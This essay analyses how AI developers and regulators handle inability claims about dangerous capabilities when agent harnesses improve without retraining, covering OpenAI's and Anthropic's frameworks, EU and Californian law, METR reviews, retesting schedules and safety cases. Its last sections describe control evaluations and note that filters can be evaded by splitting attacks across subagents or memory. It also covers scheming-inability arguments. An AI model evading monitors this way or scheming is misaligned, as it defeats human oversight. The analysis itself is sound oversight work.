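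In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached one, it still referred readers to the 2025 version. The announcement describes Critical capability as what the model can do "with the right tools and access", and the formal definition refers to a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help. OpenAI therefore counts tools as part of a model's capability, at least at this level. Under the formal definition, a better tool can push a model over the threshold without any further training.

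OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's protections in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model whose product changes every few days spends months in external deployment.

The people who would notice such a change are also now spread across several teams. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in late July, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian-language article *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). Other teams took over its work on biological and hacking risks, and OpenAI kept the framework itself. No single team now has the job of watching for the worst cases across all products. This need not weaken the evaluations, since specialists inside a product team may hear of a new feature earlier than a separate team would.

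### What changes under European and Californian law

Laws have taken much of their structure from company policies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows how one company turns two of these laws into procedures, but it reflects OpenAI's reading of its duties, and a regulator might read them differently.

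For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI keeps a Model Report, which records its risk assessment and safeguards. OpenAI will update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for calling the risks acceptable has been "materially undermined". Its examples include further training and cases where the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The second example closely matches a product update, so a change in the harness can make the report out of date even though the harness is not treated as part of the model.

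OpenAI starts a new risk assessment once it has grounds to believe that something has changed, and it updates the report after completing that assessment. Somebody must therefore suspect that the update increased the risk before the assessment begins. For claims about dangerous capabilities, that suspicion will often have to come from a test.

OpenAI says it may "from time to time" run lighter evaluations to find out whether it needs more safeguards or a new Model Report, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has changed. Lighter evaluations suit product updates because a developer could rerun a small set of hacking tasks far more often than a full assessment. But the wording doesn't require OpenAI to run them.

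There is also a fixed check. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary in any of these situations:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

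The exception for unchanged capabilities matters most for product updates, and its scope depends on what "the model's capabilities" means. If the phrase means the capabilities of the weights alone, a model that OpenAI has not retrained can never change materially, and OpenAI can skip the update every time. If it means what the model can do in the product as shipped, no one knows whether the capabilities have changed until someone runs the tests. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results in two harnesses show how much the two readings can differ. OpenAI's example of integrations that increase risk favours the broader reading, but the framework does not define the phrase.

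The exception for an imminent successor saves OpenAI from writing a report that would soon be superseded. This is usually sensible, because the stronger model is more dangerous and its assessment should cover the important risks. But customers may keep using the older model, as Claude Code customers did with Opus 4.8. Once a model is no longer among OpenAI's most capable, the six-monthly check stops applying to it, while its harness continues to improve.

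OpenAI also commits to recording, before release, the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. This could be the framework's most useful provision for claims that a model can't do something. For example, OpenAI might write that a hacking assessment assumes runs of less than a day and no memory between jobs. A product manager who wanted to offer multi-day runs would then know, without any testing, that the assessment didn't cover them. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these conditions, so outsiders can't check new features against them.

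California's law is narrower on this point. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law identifies frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them, and a product update doesn't add to that amount. The more natural reading is that a much better harness changes the product and not the model, though a lawyer could argue that it makes the model a substantially modified version. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is also its official framework under this law, but the rules in it on updating a Model Report apply only to models under the EU AI Act. It has no similar test for what counts as a substantial modification in California.

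So the same Codex update could require OpenAI to revise its European assessment of a model but not its Californian report.

### From six months of improvements to Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic once had a rule that covered harness improvements directly. Under its first policy, of September 2023, it evaluated its models every three months. It found that this pace led its staff to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round three days late, used the extra time for better elicitation, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In one domain, its evaluations were also not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for, because its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer's size, so it relied on rough predictions.

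Version 2.2 of the policy, which applied from May 2025 until the rewrite, kept the six-month threshold. Anthropic first did a quick check of new and existing models to see whether any was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed. A model qualified if its test results had improved as much as they would with four times the effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with better algorithms. It also qualified if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, explicitly including prompting and agent scaffolding, had accumulated. Better scaffolding would therefore eventually trigger a full assessment, even if the model's weights had not changed. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order one sooner.

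This rule was less strict than it looks because Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had been through a full assessment, which was normally newer and stronger. An older model in Claude Code would seldom qualify. That is reasonable if the newer model was tested with an up-to-date harness and was still well below the threshold, because the older model would then almost certainly be below it too. It is less reassuring when the newer model has crossed the threshold and the company still relies on the older one being incapable of doing so.

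Anthropic also left some room for gains between assessments, because a customer might modify a model through Anthropic's fine-tuning service or someone might steal the model and improve it. It did not mention changes made by its own product team. And it had to anticipate only techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. A harness that a company has spent months building in private may not meet that description, even though every subscriber can use it as soon as it ships.

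The February 2026 rewrite removed both the fourfold rule and the six-month rule for individual models. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the risks of Anthropic's "models and actions" as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every model publicly available on that date, so a model that has been in Claude Code for a year is still covered. The "actions" presumably include shipping a powerful new feature.

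Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis in two situations, neither of which fits a product update well. It will publish one when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. A new version of Claude Code with the same model is not a model deployment. It will also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those it has analysed. Anthropic could in principle reach that conclusion after giving an existing model better internal tools, but the policy does not specify whether this would count.

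A product update can be out for months before its first public assessment. If Anthropic ships a feature the day after a report's coverage date, publishes that report 30 days later and publishes the next one six months after that, the feature will have been out for about seven months before a report could cover it. At its 2026 pace, Claude Code would have about 160 more releases in that time.

Even the scheduled report may contain no new tests of an old model. Anthropic has to present capability evaluations for each model in scope, but it does not have to rerun them, and it may analyse similar models together. It also commits to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk. Reprinting release-day scores without comment for a model with a year of new features would be hard to reconcile with that commitment, but it would not clearly break a rule.

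The claim about novel biological weapons shows the difficulty more clearly. Anthropic partly blamed its own products for the trouble that teams had in the Mythos 5.2 exercise, so if its engineers fixed those products in January, the exercise would no longer show what a team could do with the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not have to repeat the exercise or publish anything until the next Risk Report.

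Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover more than its triggers do. Under these recommendations, a developer of a model with dangerous biological capabilities should argue that users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces". The developer would have to revise that argument when the product surfaces change. But Anthropic presents this as an ambition for all developers and says that it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

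Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not fully describe what the company must do after an update, because Anthropic covers the specific requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Some of these legal requirements may be stricter than the policy's.

### What follows if a new test goes badly

The older policy also had clearer consequences. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to treat the threshold as crossed, upgrade the safeguards and check the next threshold up. If it could not upgrade the safeguards immediately, it could use interim measures such as blocking certain responses or switching to a weaker model in the dangerous domain. As a last resort, it would withdraw the model.

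The obvious remedy for a dangerous product update is to withdraw it, but this was not among the policy's examples. If a new memory system makes an agent dangerous, the company can switch it off and return customers to the previous version. The policy would have allowed this because its list was only illustrative. Withdrawal would not stop every attacker, though, since a capable one might have copied the idea behind the update.

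Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what to do about deployment. They must explain why they think the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections against biological misuse, but for most other thresholds it no longer promises a fixed response to a bad result. It would delay development or deployment in some cases, such as if it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one.

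Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that one careful developer cannot keep the overall risk low if others carry on without safeguards. This argument applies to pausing a whole company's progress, which puts a company at a large disadvantage if it acts alone. It is much weaker for a single feature, which a company could hold back for a few weeks without falling behind in research.

### Research thresholds that already include the harness

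Both companies have thresholds for automated AI research that account for harness improvements without a special rule, because the thresholds are based on what happens to research rather than on a model's test performance.

If a better agent harness lets Anthropic's researchers double the rate of AI progress, the doubling counts towards the company's threshold because automation caused it, even if the model's weights haven't changed. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is similarly met if AI lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the company keeps up that pace for several months.

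These measures have two weaknesses as a check on product updates. They detect the effect of a better harness late, because a company sees faster progress only after the harness has been in use for some time. Other changes can also hide the harness's effect. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically while overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons.

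Anthropic can make up for some of the delay by counting progress it expects but has not yet observed. According to the filing that Zinner quotes, its November determination that it had met the threshold was not based on "what we have observed from current models", so Anthropic did not need a new model release or test result to make it.

That basis could affect whether outside review is required. Version 3.4 requires an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the determination is about future models, Anthropic could maintain that none of its current models is highly capable and that the requirement does not yet apply. It has invited outside reviewers anyway, but it could withdraw that voluntary invitation.

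### What the companies have published

Companies have issued safety documents for agent products as well as for models alone. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, refers readers to the system card for Operator, an agent that used a web browser on a customer's behalf. But Operator launched with a new model, which OpenAI had trained to control a screen, so it is not an example of a company retesting because only the harness had changed.

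Anthropic has also tied its extra reports to new models. On 10 February 2026, five days after releasing Opus 4.6, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such a report for every future model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached the research threshold. The promise did not cover the changes Anthropic made to Claude Code while Opus 4.6 was its newest Opus model.

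Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes about 60 pages to misalignment, according to its contents list. That part concentrates on Mythos 5 and a system called "Model 2", while all the other models share a section of about one page. Concentrating on the strongest models makes sense if they pose the greatest risk, but it leaves little space for asking whether an older model has become more dangerous in a newer product.

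Outside review takes even longer. On 5 November, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research, but its verdict applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Claude Code went through more than a hundred version numbers in the 113 days between those dates. METR had access to private data, so its review is much stronger evidence than a company's own summary, but customers were already using a different harness when METR published it.

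Redactions make it harder for others to update such a review. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. That is a fair reason to withhold the causes of faster research, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the evaluators' harness version, settings and token limit. Outsiders need those details to judge whether an update matters, and they reveal little about how to train a model.

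### Proposals for stricter law

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require much more than any of these texts. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before starting to train it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would run mandatory tests, and regulators could block a commercial release.

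Each of those duties begins with a new model or a release. A regulator with power over "commercial releases" might be able to cover major product updates, depending on how the law defined a release. A narrow definition would leave the same gap as SB 53.

Another part of the proposal might cover product updates more easily. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have access to AI companies much like that of employees. An evaluator with that access could see a new feature during development, ask what the last assessment had assumed, and run a few tasks before release. This would depend on the evaluator's remit, because someone assigned to oversee the training of new models might never speak to the team that ships Claude Code.

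## Whether to evaluate again at every improvement, on a schedule or on a trigger

The argument set out at the start implies that a developer must re-establish an inability claim each time the harness improves. None of the company policies or laws described above requires this. A developer could instead evaluate on fixed dates or whenever an agreed event occurs. It could also test so thoroughly at release that the results cover later updates, or stop claiming inability and rely on safeguards. The choice depends a good deal on how much a full evaluation costs.

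### What a full evaluation costs

No developer seems to have published the cost of a full evaluation, but the automated part is probably cheap. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks, with up to 32 million tokens per attempt. AISI's long hacking runs had a higher token limit and cost about $10 each on average. At that price, one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost $1,000, or about $52,000 a year if repeated weekly.

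Evaluations that need people cost more. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes red-teaming, in which researchers probe a model by hand, as slower and more expensive than benchmarks. Anthropic's exercise on novel biological weapons had 16 participants in each scenario.

Outside review adds months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer does not share. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months of work. This covered one round of criticism of a published argument and did not include running the tests. If every weekly product update needed such a review, 13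 reviews would be under way at any time, occupying the equivalent of about 17 full-time reviewers. The team left open whether a quicker review is possible.

### Testing every release

Under the strictest rule, evaluators test each new build of the product before customers get it, and the build ships only if the inability claim still holds. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, supports much of this. It recommends evaluating an accepted update in the configuration that users will get. For a harness update, that includes retained memory, tool policies and workflows, because these can change behaviour even when the weights stay the same. It also advises evaluators not to rely on the scores that led the developer to choose the update. If a product team adopts a feature because it raises a coding score, for example,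 the team still doesn't know whether the feature makes the product better at hacking.

If a model is evaluated again after every update, nobody has to guess in advance which updates matter. But Claude Code had about three releases every four days in 2026, most of them without any relevant change, and the effect of a single small update is usually too small to detect.

Agents can also change between releases. Claude Code, for example, can change through settings on Anthropic's servers and notes on the customer's computer. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent and found that its performance also changed outside recorded production releases. In the same deployment, a changing mix of human reviewers had hidden a real improvement until the researchers corrected for it. An evaluator of dangerous abilities would be especially worried about missing an improvement.

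A developer can limit the cost of checking every release by matching the size of each check to the change. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends this for robots. Engineers first analyse what a change could affect. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, which check whether an update has disturbed earlier results, while a change to the robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. For a coding agent, a new colour scheme would need no test, a new memory format would need a short test of its hacking ability, and the ability to control a screen would need a full evaluation.

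The short test has to be sensitive enough to detect an improvement. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) proposes a way to check this but leaves the experiment for later work. Researchers would build better and worse versions of an agent, for instance by giving it a stronger model or vaguer tool descriptions. They would then check whether the scores move in the right direction, how far they move, how small a change the test can detect, and whether unrelated scores stay the same. Evaluators of hacking ability could switch off compaction, or add a tool known to be useful, and see whether the short test's score changes. Without this check, an unchanged score after an update could mean either that the update is harmless or that the test is insensitive.

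### Testing at fixed intervals

On a fixed schedule, evaluators test the current product on set dates, with the features most likely to help switched on, and compare the result with the threshold. Because they do this whether or not anyone suspects a problem, they can catch the combined effect of small updates or a change that never appeared in the release notes.

The drawback is delay. In the earlier invented example, each update multiplied the odds of solving a task by 1.10, and the twelfth took the model past its threshold of 20%. If updates come weekly, the schedules compare as follows:

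| Full evaluation every | First evaluation at or after the crossing | Weeks late | Expected score by then | Evaluations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week | Week 12 | 0 | 21% | 52 |
| 4 weeks | Week 12 | 0 | 21% | 13 |
| 13 weeks | Week 13 | 1 | 23% | 4 |
| 26 weeks | Week 26 | 14 | 51% | 2 |

Running the evaluation also takes time, which adds to the delay in every row. The quarterly schedule does well here partly by luck, since evaluators would not have discovered a crossing in week 14 until 12 weeks later. If the crossing could come at any time, the average delay is half the interval, or 13 weeks for a six-monthly schedule. The 51% assumes that updates keep helping at the same rate, but real ones probably would not.

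Developers usually try to cover the time between evaluations with a safety margin. According to Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its tests. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either. DeepMind's scheming argument similarly extends to a model's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers object that this limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable. They also point out that during those months the developer is working to improve abilities that would undermine the argument, such as planning and situational awareness, because they make the model more useful. The objection applies equally to harnesses, since product teams try to get more work out of the model.

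Shortening the interval between evaluations reduces the delay, but Anthropic found that testing every three months led its staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. A developer could instead hold back its largest new features until the next scheduled evaluation while still releasing minor fixes. That would delay some launches by months, which is a serious drawback if most of the features turn out to be harmless.

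### Testing when something changes

A trigger ties the evaluation to an event instead of a date. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, propose three kinds for AI systems that companies run on their own servers:

- A capability trigger calls for a full re-evaluation. It applies if a benchmark score or the model's refusals shift by more than a set amount, or if a new dangerous ability appears.
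- A drift trigger calls for updated documentation. It applies if the model's answers to a large fixed set of prompts change measurably.
- A component trigger calls for disclosure within a fixed period. It applies if the company changes such things as the system prompt, tool access, or the amount of computation the model may use.

Most product updates would set off only the component trigger, so the company would have to announce the change but not test it. The capability trigger can't prompt a test unless someone is already running the benchmark. For inability claims, a developer could connect the two triggers by running a short automated test after each relevant component change, then a full evaluation if the score is high enough.

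In the invented example, evaluators could run 100 fresh tasks each week and start a full evaluation if the model solves 13 or more, the score at which the confidence interval reaches the threshold. About nine times in ten, they would get their first alarm by week 6, at least six weeks before the model crosses the threshold. They would also get false alarms, because a model still at its original 8% would solve 13 or more by chance about once in 18 weeks. They could rule out most of those with a second short test on other tasks, for about another $1,000. Writing enough fresh tasks may be the bigger expense.

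Someone has to act on the alarm. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) describes a procedure for companies that build many of their own agents. The companies list everything each agent depends on, run checks periodically or after relevant changes, and give each agent an owner and a path for escalating problems. These checks are meant to find agents that have broken, but an evaluator of dangerous abilities needs to know when an agent has improved. The owner should also be someone outside the product team, because a bad test result could delay that team's launch.

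Outsiders could hardly operate such a trigger themselves at present. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the system that was evaluated. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card names "gpt-5-thinking" but not the dated version OpenAI tested. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it, and Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for researchers who do it in good faith. The technical obstacle is smaller. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed version by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, which lets an evaluator check later that nothing has changed. A developer could do the same for the files and settings of a harness.

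The main risk, which Abraham and Bucknall warn about, is that companies may optimise for the reference tests while their systems drift in ways the tests don't cover. The tests can miss a change even when nobody optimises for them. For example, if the short test consists of one-hour hacking tasks, evaluators will see little effect from an update that helps only with week-long jobs. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, but accept that neither will remove the problem. Setting a fixed date for the next full evaluation, even if no test result triggers one sooner, would limit how long such a change could go unnoticed.

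### Starting from the previous assessment

A new assessment can be shorter if it builds on an old one and examines only what has changed. METR began its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with its earlier finding on GPT-5, that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to either of two dangers: AI speeding up AI research more than tenfold, or AI systems acquiring resources and operating independently of people.

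METR then checked whether the new model was an increment of that kind. It measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. This fitted the existing trend. METR also found "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives", where affordances are what a model has to work with, such as tools and access. It therefore judged that the earlier conclusion still held.

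Part of this reasoning depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not independently verify. One was that OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.

A harness update automatically meets two of METR's three conditions because it leaves the model's weights, and therefore its architecture and training, unchanged. The third is harder to establish because a new tool, a memory or a longer unattended run changes the model's affordances, and evaluators still have to determine whether that change is "risk-critical". They can use this reasoning to clear an update that makes the program start faster, but they need a test to clear one that adds screen control. METR itself reran its tasks before judging GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk increment.

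METR's measurements suggest a different reason for not worrying about Codex updates at that time. The model's estimated time horizon in the Codex harness was below one hour, although METR could not use exactly the same set of tasks. The product team would have had to nearly triple that figure just to match METR's measurement in its own harness. METR considered even a horizon of 20 hours, more than seven times that measurement, too low for either danger. An update to Codex with the same weights was very unlikely to raise the horizon that far. This argument depends on a wide margin, so a developer could not use it for a claim that is already close to failing.

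### Testing ahead of the product

A developer can also do more of the evaluation at release, by testing the model with better equipment than customers have and forecasting how much later improvements will add. METR's report includes such a forecast, made by resampling past measurements to get a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and projecting them forward. The 97.5th percentile of the projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Since this was below 20 hours, METR judged that on-trend models would pose low risk for the next six months. It warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could break the trend, and that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

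Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that to set an upper limit on risk, evaluators need a "bounding adversary", a red team that stands in for the people they are worried about and is at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, are probably more numerous and more skilled than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. This works for a fixed deployment. If scaffolding keeps improving, the red team would also have to stand in for everyone who might improve it, which means the whole machine-learning research community, and no company can hire a team that capable.

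Redwood recommends combining forecasting with monitoring. For monitoring, the developer evaluates a fixed deployment that conservatively approximates current conditions, and repeats the evaluation as scaffolding and post-training methods advance. The real deployment keeps changing, but the developer treats it as a series of short periods in which nothing changes.

For a coding agent, the fixed deployment could include every public tool, week-long runs, expert-written notes, and the features planned for next quarter. The old result still applies as long as the shipped harness offers no more than this. The evaluators test again when the product is about to exceed those limits or when others publish a better method. The developer is well placed to do this because it knows its own product plans, although it cannot predict what outside researchers will invent.

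The proposal requires the AI software to remain secure on the developer's servers, so that the developer can notice an improvement and respond. Claude Code's harness runs largely on customers' computers, and customers can write their own harnesses. But the model's weights stay with Anthropic, which can restrict the model if a new evaluation shows that it is dangerous. If someone stole the weights, a later evaluation could still reveal the danger, but Anthropic could no longer withdraw the model.

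Forecasts are weak support for a strong claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with part of the hacking argument by Goemans and colleagues. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. For 95% confidence in the whole part, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett, Fox and colleagues expect this to be especially hard for judgements about future outcomes. If six components reach 99.3% and the seventh is a forecast that warrants only 90%, confidence in the whole part falls to 86%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent. A developer with several separate arguments for the same claim could reach higher confidence in it.

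Monitoring makes the forecast easier to defend because the forecast has to cover only the period until the next test. A product team can predict fairly reliably what it will ship in the next month, but much less reliably what it will ship over the next year.

However, the evaluators' advantage has to extend to the whole agent. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues modelled DeepMind's system as 11 components, including memory, tools and human reviewers, and found that DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in deployment.

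### Keeping the safety case up to date

A developer who retests also needs to know which parts of the safety argument the new result affects. Dynamic safety cases address this need. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) credits the term to Denney, Pai and Habli, who wanted engineers to keep assuring a system's safety throughout its life. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous systems, requires safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a system may be violating a safety claim.

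Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, summarise their proposal: developers write the argument in a form that software can check, link its claims to live measurements, and revise it semi-automatically. For the invented hacking case, the links might look like this:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Someone reviews the claim if |
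|---|---|---|
| The model solves fewer than 20% of the tasks | Score on the weekly short test | It solves 13 or more out of 100 |
| The evaluators' harness is at least as good as the shipped one | Scores in both harnesses | The shipped harness scores higher |
| Agents do not work unattended for more than a day | Longest run in the usage logs | A run passes 24 hours |

The third row shows what this adds to a simple retest. From a 30-hour run, the developer learns that customers are now using the agent in a way the evaluators never tested, though the run doesn't prove that the model has become better at hacking.

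Lee and colleagues also give a pattern for arguing that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U", which may be an update to scaffolding or tools. The developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that safety results are not significantly worse than the previous version's, and that the indicators remain within limits set in advance. The fixed limits protect against gradual drift better than the comparison with the previous version does, because they do not change with each release.

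In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most work on safety cases for frontier AI misuses the method by asking whether a finished system is safe to deploy. In established safety engineering, the case begins with development and continues until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced the risks throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. After release, military engineers keep re-evaluating their plans for possible problems until they retire the equipment.

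On this view, a product team would consider hazards before building a feature. A team planning agents that work unattended for a week, for example, would record how that might help an attacker, decide whether to limit the feature, and say what evidence it needed before launch. Evaluators would no longer be the first to ask whether an update is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues support their position mainly by comparison with other industries. They also offer an illustrative case, but no trial showing that the method works for AI.

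Keeping such a case current could take a lot of work. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) notes that traditional assurance cases assume that the product is fairly stable and that people manage changes to it. With AI systems, prompts, tools and models may change too fast for people to maintain the case by hand. Automated indicators would reduce the work for routine updates, since people would have to review only the claims that the system flags. But people would still have to notice when a new feature creates a danger that no claim or indicator in the case covers.

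### Relying on safeguards instead

If a model is about to cross a threshold anyway, frequent retesting gains little time. In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He was partly right. By November 2026, developers had dropped some inability claims but still made others, such as Anthropic's denial of CB-2 capabilities.

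A developer who takes this route assumes that the model can do the dangerous thing and tests whether the safeguards would stop it. Some tests check whether the model refuses dangerous requests. In control evaluations, the evaluators assume that the model itself is trying to get around the safety measures. Human red-teamers, often with AI assistance, devise strategies for the model, and the evaluators test whether it can carry them out. Shlegeris compares this to a bank taking precautions in case some of its tellers are dishonest.

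This helps with product updates because the developer no longer relies on a claim of inability, which a better harness could undermine. The new argument can still fail after an update, though, because safeguards also depend on the harness. A filter that reads one conversation at a time might miss an attack that ten subagents divide among themselves, or one that an agent with memory spreads over several weeks. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues describe a similar danger with a misaligned model, which might combine file reads, requests to other programs and configuration changes that each look harmless. The developer therefore has to retest the safeguards when it adds features such as subagents or memory.

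When Transformer reported on those tests, METR's Lawrence Chan considered them rudimentary and unstandardised, and thought it nearly impossible to build a credible safety case on them. His assessment is now almost two years old and predates the models for which developers rely most heavily on safeguards.

Retesting safeguards has practical advantages. If an update changes which content a filter checks, evaluators know where to look and can start by repeating attacks that the old version blocked. If one gets through, the developer may be able to repair the filter without withdrawing the feature. But strict safeguards hinder legitimate users, such as a security researcher whose request for exploit code goes to an older model. A developer therefore has a reason to keep using an inability argument while the margin is wide. Buhl and colleagues expect the move to relying on safeguards to come with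 systems that have significantly more dangerous capabilities.
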